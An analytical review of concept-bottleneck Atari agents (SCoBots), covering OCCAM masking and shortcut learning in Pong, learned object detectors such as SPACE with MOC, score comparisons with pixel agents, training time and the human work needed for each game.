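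Blüml and colleagues attribute this to networks' tendency to learn from whichever useful cue is easiest to pick up. In a picture, the ball is right next to the paddle when the two meet, so a filter that covers one small patch can detect both of them together, while the enemy is on the far side of the court. In a vector, distance on the court doesn't matter, because the network can use the height of the enemy as easily as the height of the ball. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the result that the vector agents did even worse than the pixel agents. To test it, someone could train a network without local filters on the same masked pictures and see whether the shortcut comes back.

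### Whether the Pong repair needs symbols

Blüml and colleagues read the SCoBot work as claiming that fixing the Pong shortcut requires turning the frame into symbols, and they conclude from these scores that OCCAM fixes it without doing so. They are right about the behaviour in Pong. A convolutional network with masked input can beat the lazy enemy without anyone having to define a relational concept or decide that the enemy is a distraction.

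The object vector doesn't represent a SCoBot well, however, because it contains positions but no relations and still includes the enemy. Pruning the enemy makes copying it impossible, but a masked agent still sees the enemy and may copy it. The results for binary masks and planes are rather uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from about −2 to 20. Each figure comes from only three trained agents, so quite possibly one learned the shortcut and the other two didn't. Random repeats also change which mask looks best.

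Blüml and colleagues tested a C51 pixel agent without any masking. It scored 18 against the lazy enemy, higher than three of the four kinds of masked agent, but only 1.3 with repeated actions.

Outside Pong, the masks helped with visual changes but often failed when the gameplay changed. The first two rows below change only colours, and the rest change the gameplay. Each cell again shows the score on the original game, then the score on the modified one, without repeated actions.

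| Game | Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Boxers recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Riverraid | New colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,938 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Freeway | Cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 |
| MsPacman | Second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 |
| Riverraid | Straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,938 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

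The straight river is the most instructive row, because masking made things worse. OCCAM treats the river banks as background and removes them, yet the masked agents scored about 8,000 points in the original game, where hitting a bank destroys the jet. They can't have seen the banks, so they must have learned the course of the river, perhaps with the help of the objects floating on it. Masking was meant to prevent one shortcut, but it forced the agents to adopt this one, which was useless when the river took a different shape. The pixel agents could see the banks and lost only about 15 per cent.

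In MsPacman, the masked agents couldn't see the maze walls but still played the first maze better than the pixel agents, so they too must have memorized where the walls were. But the pixel agents also failed in the new maze, even though they could see its walls, so showing an agent the walls doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

Changes in appearance can also break a masked agent if they disrupt how objects are sorted. When a variation of Amidar drew the enemy warriors as pigs, the pixel agents' scores barely changed, but the agents with planes dropped from 526 points to 108, probably because the pigs no longer appeared on the layer that showed enemies during training.

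Blüml and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the benefit as inconsistent across games and say that abstraction alone is not enough when a game's logic changes.

### Robust agents and readable agents

These tests measure robustness, which is how much of its score an agent keeps when the game changes. Robustness is separate from readability, and some agents in this literature have only one of the two. The unguided SCoBot for Pong has a readable tree that follows the wrong paddle. The agent with object masks beats the lazy enemy, but its network is as opaque as any pixel agent's. ORBiT, which also coped well with modified games, is equally opaque.

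OCCAM's success in Pong therefore doesn't fully replace the ability to inspect an agent. If one of its agents had learned to follow the enemy, inspection would not have revealed it. Blüml and colleagues knew to test a lazy enemy because other researchers had already found the shortcut in a SCoBot's decision tree. Masked agents can only be judged by experiments like this one, which someone must first think to run.

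A large suite of modified games partly makes up for this, since researchers can run all 224 variations without suspecting anything in particular. But a suite covers only the changes its makers thought of. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* also warns that agents may eventually overfit to HackAtari as it becomes popular. HackAtari's variations have no common scale of difficulty, so a 40 per cent loss in one game may be more worrying than a 60 per cent loss in another.

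The 2025 comparison measured how much score the SCoBots lost in each game but didn't use their trees to find out why, which is where readable policies could help most. When a SCoBot fails in a modified game, a researcher could trace the path its tree follows and look for the test that goes wrong, such as a threshold on the speed of a car that has stopped moving. This analysis, which isn't possible for a masked network, would identify a specific fault that pruning or retraining could address.

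## Replacing the game's memory with learned detectors

Anyone tracing a decision through a SCoBot's tree has to trust that the object list gives the correct positions. In nearly all SCoBot experiments so far, that list came from the console's memory through OCAtari, an extractor that Delfosse and colleagues call "quasi-perfect". This makes the comparison with pixel agents unfair, because a pixel agent has to learn what a ball looks like as well as how to respond to it, while these SCoBots were given the ball's coordinates. Relying on the console's memory also limits where the method can be used, since a robot's camera, for example, supplies only pixels.

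A fairer test would replace OCAtari with a detector that learns to find objects on the screen.

### SPACE: finding objects by redrawing the picture

The detector researchers have used most with SCoBots is SPACE (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020). It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then redraws the picture from that code. It is trained to redraw pictures accurately, so nobody has to label objects.

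SPACE lays a grid over the frame, and each cell can report at most one object. The cell describes this object with four separate codes:

- Presence is whether the cell has found an object at all.
- Place is the object's size and its location relative to the cell.
- Depth determines which object is in front when two overlap.
- Appearance is what the object looks like, including its outline.

A second part of the network redraws the background from a few large segments. SPACE then combines the two parts at every pixel:

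$$p(x) = \alpha\, p(x \mid \text{objects}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{k} \pi_k\, p(x \mid \text{background segment } k)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the pixel that belongs to an object, and the weights $\pi_k$ divide the rest among the background segments.

SPACE suits a SCoBot because software can convert its separate place code directly into coordinates. The appearance code is less convenient because it is an unlabeled list of numbers, which another program has to classify as an object such as "ball" or "paddle".

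Objects of a few pixels are hard for this kind of network to detect because they barely affect how well it redraws the frame. A ball 2 pixels wide and 4 high covers 8 of the 33,600 pixels on an Atari screen, or 0.02 per cent. If SPACE leaves the ball out, its redrawn frame is almost as accurate, but an agent that relies on SPACE can't play Pong.

SPACE also needs an expected object size in advance. Lin and colleagues found that SPACE may split a large object into several boxes if this size is too small, and may miss small objects if the size is too large. This makes the size hard to choose for a game with a tiny ball and a tall paddle. The balance between the two parts of the network matters too, because either part, if powerful enough, can learn to redraw the whole scene by itself. Lin and colleagues kept the background part weak, and SPACE tended to list static things such as the shields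 in Space Invaders as objects.

They had no object labels for Atari, so they judged its results there by looking at pictures. Later measurements were much less favorable.

### MOC: using motion and continuity

*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that SPACE often failed to find the objects in games such as Pong. In Space Invaders it found most of them, but the appearance codes of different classes were so mixed together that a simple classifier had trouble telling them apart. The paper's training scheme, MOC, adds a loss for each problem.

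To compute the motion loss, a program first builds a background image from the most common value of each pixel over many frames. It then subtracts this image from a frame to find the moving objects and draws boxes around them. The loss trains SPACE's presence and place codes to match these boxes. SPACE with MOC therefore relies partly on a hand-written rule, which works well on Atari because most backgrounds stand still.

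The continuity loss compares the objects in one frame with those in the next:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{OC}} = \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij} \cdot S(o_t^i,\, o_{t+1}^j)$$

$S$ measures how similar the appearance codes of two objects are. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ is negative if object $j$ is both the nearest to object $i$ and the most similar to it, and 1 otherwise. Lowering the loss makes the ball's code in one frame more like its code in the next, and less like the paddle's. It also pushes apart the codes of two identical aliens, which is unhelpful for sorting objects into classes. Even so, with one labelled example per class, a classifier using the new codes was right 65 per cent of the time, about 3.5 times as often as with SPACE's original codes.

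Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared both versions with REM, OCAtari's memory method. The figures are F1 scores in per cent:

| Game | SPACE | SPACE with MOC | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| MsPacman | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

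The averages also include Carnival and Riverraid. MOC's average was more than double SPACE's but still clearly below REM's. MOC beat REM in MsPacman, probably because the blinking ghosts lower REM's score.

Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that MOC favours objects that move, and they reduce the problem by shifting weight away from the motion loss as detection improves. But the ladders and platforms in Kangaroo never move, so they would be part of the background picture and the motion loss would not help SPACE find them.

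### Changing the detector after training

An F1 score doesn't show how much the remaining errors matter in play. To find out, Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues trained simple concept-bottleneck agents on object positions from memory, then switched them to learned detectors without any further training. These are the average scores:

| Source of positions during the test | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
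| Memory, as in training | 20 | 36 |
| SPACE with MOC | −11 | 8.4 |
| SPACE | −21 | −3.5 |

With SPACE alone, the Pong agents lost every point. With MOC they still lost most of their matches, so a high detection score (an F1 of 87.4 per cent in Pong) is evidently not enough for agents that had never encountered a missing ball. Results varied a lot (standard deviation 12), and the best agent averaged 4.8.

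### The noise test

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether SCoBots can learn to cope with detection errors by training agents on OCAtari's object lists with errors added. Each object had a 5 per cent chance of going undetected, and random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels shifted its position along each axis. The agents learned policies comparable to those learned without noise in eight of the nine games, and performance was noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

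This is impressive because velocity comes from subtracting one position from another. If the noise in each frame is independent, the error in velocity along one axis has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 pixels per step. The ball in the invented Pong frame moves 4 pixels sideways and 3 pixels down per step, so the error would be about as large as the movement. The agents must have relied on concepts that are less sensitive to noise, or averaged out the errors by making small moves over several steps.

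But the test is easier than working with a real detector. Its noise is based on MOC's detection results, yet MOC's F1 score of 77.3 per cent implies an error rate far above 5 per cent. If precision and recall were equal, the detector would miss nearly a quarter of the objects. The test also used neural SCoBots rather than the distilled trees, in which an error of a pixel or two can flip a comparison close to its threshold.

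The type of error matters even more than the amount. Random errors vary from frame to frame, so they partly cancel out over a few frames. If a detector misses the ball at random in 5 per cent of frames, it will miss it twice in a row only once in 400 frames. But a real detector may lose the ball whenever it passes in front of a certain part of the background, or mistake one class for another in every frame. An agent can't average out these consistent errors. The noise test also included no confusion between classes.

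### An end-to-end SCoBot

Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBot that starts from pixels and uses a learned detector throughout. It works in five steps:

1. SPACE with MOC finds objects in the frame. A filter discards boxes outside the area where the game's moving objects can appear.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the appearance codes into groups, one for each class of object in the game. A small set of frames with OCAtari's labels then supplies a name for each group.
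3. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which gives it a previous position.
4. The usual fixed functions compute the relational concepts.
5. PPO trains a network on these concepts for 10 million frames, and ECLAIRE turns the network into rules.

The detector needed only 2,048 four-frame sequences from random play. People still had to supply some knowledge, including the number of classes, their names and the areas for the filter. The detector was trained separately from PPO, so the game's reward could not cause leakage through the position estimates.

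The tracker is a weak point. It drops any object that goes undetected in a frame and treats the object as new if it reappears in the next. If the detector misses the ball in one frame, the agent therefore also lacks the ball's velocity in the next. When objects overlap for several frames, the tracker can lose them or mix them up.

Grandien and colleagues tested detection and naming on three games. Boxing had the highest F-score. Pong was slightly lower, because the detector often missed the ball. Skiing was the worst, with only about four in five objects found and correctly named, and many trees labelled as the player.

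That mistake would be disastrous for a SCoBot, because many of its concepts, and the expert reward for Skiing, depend on the player's position. Grandien and colleagues left Skiing out of their playing tests for a different reason, its delayed reward.

### Scores with learned objects

The table shows the effect of the detector separately from the effect of turning the network into rules. True objects come from OCAtari, and learned objects come from SPACE with MOC. All the networks have two hidden layers. The Pong agents used a pruned set of concepts, while the Boxing agents used the full set.

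| Objects | Action choice | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| True | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

For comparison, the pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing, with twice as many training frames.

In Pong, the SCoBot's success did not depend on access to the console's memory. With learned objects, its network did about as well as a pixel agent, and the complete system with rules was only 2 points behind. In Boxing, using the learned detector lowered the score by 28 points, and adding the rules lowered it by another 13, so the fairer comparison clearly favours the pixel agent.

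Boxing suffered most, although its detector had the best F-score. One possible reason is that the F-score did not cover the tracker, which may have made errors when the two boxers overlapped, as they often do. Another is that boxers change shape when they punch. A bounding box that includes an outstretched arm has its centre further forward, so it could count as a correct detection but still mislead an agent about whether its opponent is within reach. Grandien and colleagues did not test either explanation.

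These scores are also fragile. Each is an average of five episodes from a single training run. Grandien and colleagues tried four configurations for each game, with one or two hidden layers and pruned or unpruned concepts, and the table shows only the best. For rules on learned objects, the four configurations scored 14.4, −3.2, −3.8 and −7.6 in Pong, so three of them lost on average.

The −7.6 came from the two-layer agent with unpruned concepts, and the detector isn't the main cause. The same agent's network scored 16.8 on learned objects, while its rules scored only 4.8 even on true ones. Most of the loss came from extracting rules from a network with a long concept vector. With one layer and unpruned concepts, the rules scored higher on learned objects (−3.2) than on true ones (−15.8). The detector can't plausibly explain that difference, which probably reflects chance in training and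 rule extraction.

Training with the detector seems to help a great deal. Agents that were given SPACE with MOC only after training averaged −11 in Pong, whereas Grandien and colleagues' best networks, which had trained with it, averaged 16.8. The two experiments used different agents and concepts, so training with the detector may not explain the whole gap, but an agent can plausibly learn to compensate for its detector's consistent errors.

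Such adaptation can make a policy harder to read. Suppose a detector always places the ball 5 pixels too low. PPO would learn to keep the paddle 5 pixels above the reported position, and the agent would play well. A person reading the rules would see the agent deliberately aim above the ball and might take this for a clever strategy or a fault. To find the real cause, she would have to compare the object list with the screen.

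### Slots and pretrained segmentation models

Newer detectors may be more accurate, but many don't produce named concepts. Several build on Slot Attention, a 2020 method that *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as central to much of the work on learning objects without labels. The network starts with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image. Over several rounds, each slot comes to represent one region, ideally a single object.

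Slot Attention's slots have no names, unlike those in a SCoBot's concept vector, and no single number in them represents height or speed. Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues tested Slot Attention on the same eight Atari games as SPACE. It scored 4 without MOC and 95 with it on a measure of how well it grouped pixels into objects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. But even with MOC, its codes separated the object classes much less well than SPACE's did (37 against 69 per cent on a clustering measure), which makes it harder for a program to name the objects it finds.

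*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, which plans ahead using slots from this type of detector. None of its eight test tasks is an Atari game. COMET gives each slot a learned score for its relevance to the decision. This score could show a person that the agent is using the ball but, like an object saliency map, it doesn't show how the agent uses it.

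Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) used a stronger kind of detector for Atari in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. A person marks the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12. A segmentation model such as Cutie, pretrained on natural images, then tracks those objects through the rest of the game. The agent, OC-STORM, learns a model of how the game unfolds and trains its policy on play simulated by that model.

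Zhang and colleagues tested it on 26 games with only 100,000 frames of training each. Its mean human-normalised score was 134.8 per cent, compared with 114.2 per cent for the same agent without objects. The median rose only from 42.5 to 43.8 per cent, and by the scores they report, Krull alone accounts for more than half of the increase in the mean. In Pong the score rose from 18 to the maximum of 21.

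OC-STORM comes closer to named concepts than slots do, because a person chooses each object and knows which vector belongs to the ball. But Cutie represents the ball with 2,048 unnamed numbers, and the agent also receives the whole picture at low resolution. The agent can use information from anywhere on the screen, so it has no concept bottleneck.

The same segmentation models could still be useful for a SCoBot. They mark which pixels belong to each object, so a short program could calculate the object's centre and pass it to the usual relation functions. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and it would not yet work in every game. In 13 of their 26 games, including Breakout, Freeway and MsPacman, the models could not consistently find every object that matters for play.

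## What the bottlenecks cost in score, computation and human work

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots play Atari games at least as well as pixel agents when OCAtari supplies the objects. They trained both kinds of agent on nine games, for 20 million frames with three random seeds. They trained separate sets of pixel agents on two versions of the Atari software, v4 and v5, but trained SCoBots only on v5. The result depends heavily on which set of pixel agents the SCoBots are compared with.

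### Scores in nine games

| Game | Unguided SCoBot (v5) | Guided SCoBot (v5) | Pixel agent (v5) | Pixel agent (v4) | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
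| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

During each training run, the researchers tested the agent every 500,000 frames and kept the best version. They then tested that version on fresh random seeds. Each agent's score is the average of 60 episodes across the three runs.

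The claim of parity mostly holds on v5. Delfosse and colleagues write that SCoBots do slightly better than pixel agents in Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. That list matches the results for the unguided agents, but not the guided ones. The guided agents scored 69.0 in Boxing against the pixel agents' 90.3, and they easily beat the pixel agents in Skiing, which is not on the list.

Two of the ties and wins mean very little. In Skiing, the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents have the same average and standard deviation (10,333), so both probably fell into the same fixed behaviour without learning to ski. In Seaquest, the guided SCoBot scored almost three times as much as the pixel agent but only about 12 per cent of the human reference.

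Even that 12 per cent depends on which human reference score is used. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores that DeepMind distributes with its DQN software, which include human scores of 42,055 in Seaquest and 12.1 in Boxing. With these scores, the guided SCoBot reaches under 6 per cent in Seaquest, and its Boxing result falls from about 1,640 to 574 per cent.

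### Whether the scores belong to networks or trees

The decision tree is the readable part of a SCoBot, so it matters whether these scores come from trees or from the networks that the trees imitate. This is unclear from the paper's table. In the caption of the main results figure, "SCoBots" refers to guided decision trees, and the unguided agents are described as networks. If the table follows the same convention, its guided scores come from trees and its unguided scores from networks. However, the testing procedure described with the table picks the best version from the training run. This fits networks better, because VIPER only produces a tree after training.

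The evidence is weaker whether the guided scores come from trees or networks. If they come from trees, comparing guided with unguided agents mixes the effects of guidance and distillation, and some of the loss in Boxing may come from imperfect copying. If all the scores come from networks, the table contains no score for a fully readable policy.

Pruning is still the more likely cause of the Boxing result. Boxing is the only one of the nine games where Delfosse and colleagues removed the objects' previous positions. They also removed speed and velocity, so the guided agent received its opponent's current position but not its direction of movement. By contrast, the score fell by only about 2 points when Grandien and colleagues turned their best Boxing network into rules with the true objects.

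### Why the baseline matters

The v4 and v5 experiments differ in three ways:

- **Repeated actions:** V5 includes the random repeats used in some of the OCCAM tests, at the same rate of one action in four. On v4, the emulator always obeys the agent.
- **Frame skip:** An agent on v5 chooses an action once every five frames, compared with once every four on v4.
- **Reward clipping:** The v4 agents trained on clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. On v5, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents trained on the game's actual points.

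Delfosse and colleagues chose v5 to prevent overfitting, since random repeats make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. This is recommended practice. They add that it makes their pixel agents "overall slightly worse" than earlier ones, which is a fair description of Pong but not of Kangaroo. The human-normalised scores for Kangaroo are

$$\text{guided SCoBot (v5)}: \quad 100 \times \frac{4050 - 52}{3035 - 52} \approx 134$$

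$$\text{pixel agent (v5)}: \quad 100 \times \frac{790 - 52}{3035 - 52} \approx 25$$

$$\text{pixel agent (v4)}: \quad 100 \times \frac{13297 - 52}{3035 - 52} \approx 444$$

Both pixel agents use PPO and trained for the same number of frames, but the SCoBot scores five times as much as one and less than a third as much as the other.

The same reversal appears across the nine games, with SCoBots clearly ahead of the pixel agents on v5 and slightly behind those on v4. The median human-normalised score, which keeps Boxing from dominating the result, is 91 per cent for unguided SCoBots and 108 per cent for guided ones, compared with 58 per cent for pixel agents on v5 and 118 per cent on v4.

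The cause of the gap is uncertain because no experiment changed one setting at a time, but the pattern of scores suggests reward clipping. In Pong, Freeway and Tennis, points mostly come one at a time, so clipping changes little, and the pixel agents did about as well on both versions. The v4 agents did far better in Asterix and Kangaroo, which award points in much larger amounts. Large rewards can destabilise PPO because it also trains a network to predict future reward, and that network's errors grow with the size of the rewards. In Bowling, the unclipped agents did twice as well, perhaps because clipping gives the same reward for knocking down one pin as for knocking down several.

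Repeated actions are probably not the main problem in Kangaroo. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists a DQN score of 10,745 in that game with repeated actions, although DQN trained for ten times as many frames.

Neither comparison is really fair. The v4 pixel agents played an easier version of each game. The v5 pixel agents seem to have had a poorly suited training setup. The SCoBots also trained on v5 without reward clipping, but their initial learning rate was four times as high. Delfosse and colleagues could have made a fair comparison by training SCoBots on v4, or pixel agents on v5 with clipped rewards.

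Points are also a poor measure of progress in Kangaroo. The paper gives no completion rate for the v4 pixel agents, so their 13,297 points don't necessarily mean they got further than the guided SCoBot, which completed the level.

### Agents that receive only positions

In an earlier experiment, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on object lists, without relations or a tree, to check that OCAtari was usable for training. They trained the agents on eight games, again for 20 million frames with three seeds, and did no tuning. The agents received only the x and y positions of each moving object in the last two frames and used a network the size of a SCoBot's to choose actions.

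They report that these agents performed at least on par with pixel agents, but they present the scores only as a chart. The experiment used both v4 and v5, so it has the same problem with baselines. Still, it suggests that replacing the picture with an accurate list of positions doesn't lower scores much at this training budget. Grandien and colleagues found that with a learned detector, scores fell a little in Pong and a lot in Boxing.

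### What pixel agents reach with larger budgets

PPO with 20 million frames is a modest opponent by current standards. Researchers usually train Atari agents for 200 million frames, and the better pixel agents now score far more than PPO. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) presents BTR, an extension of DQN designed for a desktop computer. Over 60 games, BTR's mean score was 21.6 times the human level, compared with 2.3 times for DQN. (These are the highest scores during training, and a few games with enormous scores raise the mean.)

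Clark and colleagues then gave BTR a longer memory with a method called RISE. A pretrained image network summarises each frame once, and RISE stores the summaries so that the agent can look back over 160 observations without processing the images again. RISE raised the interquartile mean by 35.6 per cent.

For each game, the table compares the higher of the two SCoBot scores with the scores of three pixel agents from Clark and colleagues' results. Dreamer-v3 learns a model of the game and trains inside that model. All three pixel agents trained for 200 million frames with repeated actions.

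| Game | Best SCoBot, 20M frames | DQN | BTR with RISE | Dreamer-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 2,803 | 332,399 | 441,763 |
| Bowling | 137 | 30 | 31 | 250 |
| Boxing | 97 | 79 | 100 | 100 |
| Freeway | 33 | 26 | 34 | 34 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 10,745 | 13,690 | 12,229 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 2,416 | 256,634 | 356,584 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −16,282 | −9,682 | −29,965 |
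| Tennis | 2.4 | −3 | 24 | −3 |

SCoBots beat DQN in seven games and practically tied it in Seaquest with a tenth of the training. They also came close to the maximum score in Boxing, Freeway and Pong. In Asterix and Seaquest, where a good player can keep accumulating points, BTR with RISE scored about 65 and 106 times as much as SCoBots, respectively. SCoBots did better than BTR with RISE in Bowling and Skiing, but the Skiing agent had the extra reward that its designers wrote.

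It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the bottleneck and how much from the shorter training and older learning algorithm. The object list probably doesn't limit SCoBots in Asterix, since ORBiT averaged over 213,000 points there from object positions. But ORBiT's policy is a transformer, and a tree small enough to read may be unable to play that well. Nobody seems to have published results for a SCoBot trained for 200 million frames, so there is no direct evidence.

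Pixel agents have also improved at games that reward exploration. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduces Wayfarer, which learns its own skills from the screen, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, it has the best results on ten especially difficult games, and it gains most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Unlike the skills in NEXUS, Wayfarer's have no names in advance, so a person has to watch the agent to guess what each one is for.

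*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual human reference for Atari scores as a person with two hours of play. It reports that some agents average more than 10,000 per cent of that level, but that none reaches an average of 80 per cent of human world records. A SCoBot at 108 per cent of the usual reference is therefore a competent player, but far below both the best pixel agents and the best people.

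### Training time

Delfosse and colleagues measured the time, in hours and minutes, that each agent took to train for 20 million frames on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

| Game | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent | Unguided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 7:08 | 8:07 | 12:12 |
| Bowling | 7:17 | 11:13 | 8:20 |
| Boxing | 7:26 | 11:20 | 7:32 |
| Freeway | 7:34 | 11:13 | 9:44 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 10:43 | 21:21 |
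| Pong | 5:42 | 10:55 | 7:41 |
| Seaquest | 8:53 | 10:51 | 25:12 |
| Skiing | 7:02 | 10:37 | 8:38 |
| Tennis | 11:19 | 12:08 | 11:25 |
| Mean | 7:35 | 10:47 | 12:27 |

Guided SCoBots, which don't process images and have a tiny network, trained about 30 per cent faster than pixel agents on average. Unguided SCoBots also trained faster than pixel agents in six games, but they took about twice as long in Kangaroo and more than twice as long in Seaquest, so their average training time was longer than the pixel agents'.

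Kangaroo and Seaquest have many objects and therefore very many relations, whose values the software computes one after another on the processor at every step. Pruning cut training time by almost two-thirds in Seaquest and by more than two-thirds in Kangaroo. In Boxing, which has only two fighters, it saved 6 minutes.

The saving therefore depends on a person deciding in advance which concepts to compute, and on reading objects from memory. A SCoBot that ran a neural detector on every frame would have to process images as a pixel agent does, and would probably lose most or all of its speed advantage.

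If training time grows in proportion to the number of frames, this software would take about three days to train a guided SCoBot on 200 million frames and about five days to train an unguided one. An unguided run on Seaquest would take ten and a half days. Clark and colleagues' agent trains on the same number of frames in less than a day, though on a newer graphics card. Delfosse and colleagues point out that better software could save much of this time, because graphics cards are well suited to computing thousands of simple differences at once. JAXtari already trains agents on object lists far faster, though without the SCoBot's relations.

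### Human work for each game

A pixel agent needs almost no human work for a new game. Lintunen and Machado, for instance, used the same settings for all ten of their games. A guided SCoBot needs people to do four things:

1. Decode the game's memory so that the extractor can list its objects.
2. Choose the functions that compute relations.
3. Prune the concepts and actions.
4. Write an additional reward, if the game's own reward is misleading or comes too late.

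Decoding is probably the most laborious step, but people only have to do it once per game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues have published their code and the scripts they used to analyse the memory, so later researchers can get the object lists without repeating that work. The lists cover only Atari games, so someone who wanted to use a SCoBot on a new task would have to build or train another extractor, although the scripts can be adapted to other simulators.

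Choosing relations was less work than it sounds, because Delfosse and colleagues used one general set of functions for every game. The work came in pruning. For each game, they went through 13 kinds of concept and up to 18 joystick actions and decided what to keep. These are the relations that the guided agents kept:

| Game | Relation functions kept | Nearest objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Directed distance, velocity | No |
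| Bowling | Directed distance | 4 |
| Boxing | Directed distance | No |
| Freeway | Directed distance, speed | 4 |
| Kangaroo | Directed distance, velocity | 2 |
| Pong | Directed distance, velocity | No |
| Seaquest | None | No |
| Skiing | Directed distance, velocity, centre | 2 |
| Tennis | Directed distance, speed, trajectory | No |

Nearly every agent kept the directed distance, and none kept the Euclidean distance or the colour name. A person setting up an agent for a new game could therefore save some effort by starting from a short default list of concepts.

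According to the table, the guided Seaquest agent received only object properties, such as positions and orientations, and no relations. This would explain why it trained so much faster than the unguided agent. The lack of relations is strange, though, because in a separate test Seaquest was the only game where removing them made the neural agents significantly worse. If the table is correct, one of the biggest improvements from guidance came from an agent without relations, the main feature of the second bottleneck.

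Extra rewards take few lines of code but a lot of knowledge about the game. The Kangaroo reward relies on the floors being 48 pixels apart, so it wouldn't work in any other game. Writing a reward can also take several attempts, as it did in Skiing, where each training run took about seven hours. The training times in the table don't include failed attempts or the time people spent reading trees and deciding what to change.

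Delfosse and colleagues don't report how many hours of human work these steps took, so the overall cost is hard to judge. Human time is probably worth more than the three hours of computing that a guided SCoBot saves per run. For a single agent, the work would be worthwhile only if someone needed to read or correct its policy. The human work per agent falls when researchers train many agents on the same game.

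### The games that are missing

Delfosse and colleagues chose nine of the 44 games that OCAtari's memory method covered, and they don't explain how. They discuss the absence of only one type, maze games such as MsPacman, whose walls aren't in the object list. They say platform games pose a similar difficulty, but they include Kangaroo, which is a platform game.

The selection also lacks the games that require long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, even though OCAtari can list their objects. The main problem in these games is that an untrained agent hardly ever reaches a reward, and named relations would not solve it. A person could write a reward for the route, as in Kangaroo, but it would have to cover a whole maze of rooms.

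Both omissions probably make SCoBots look better than they would on the full set of games. The 2025 study of modified games included SCoBots for 15 games, compared with the original nine. But properly estimating how much the bottlenecks lower scores would require testing SCoBot trees and well-tuned pixel agents on the same versions of several dozen games, including some that people expect SCoBots to play badly.
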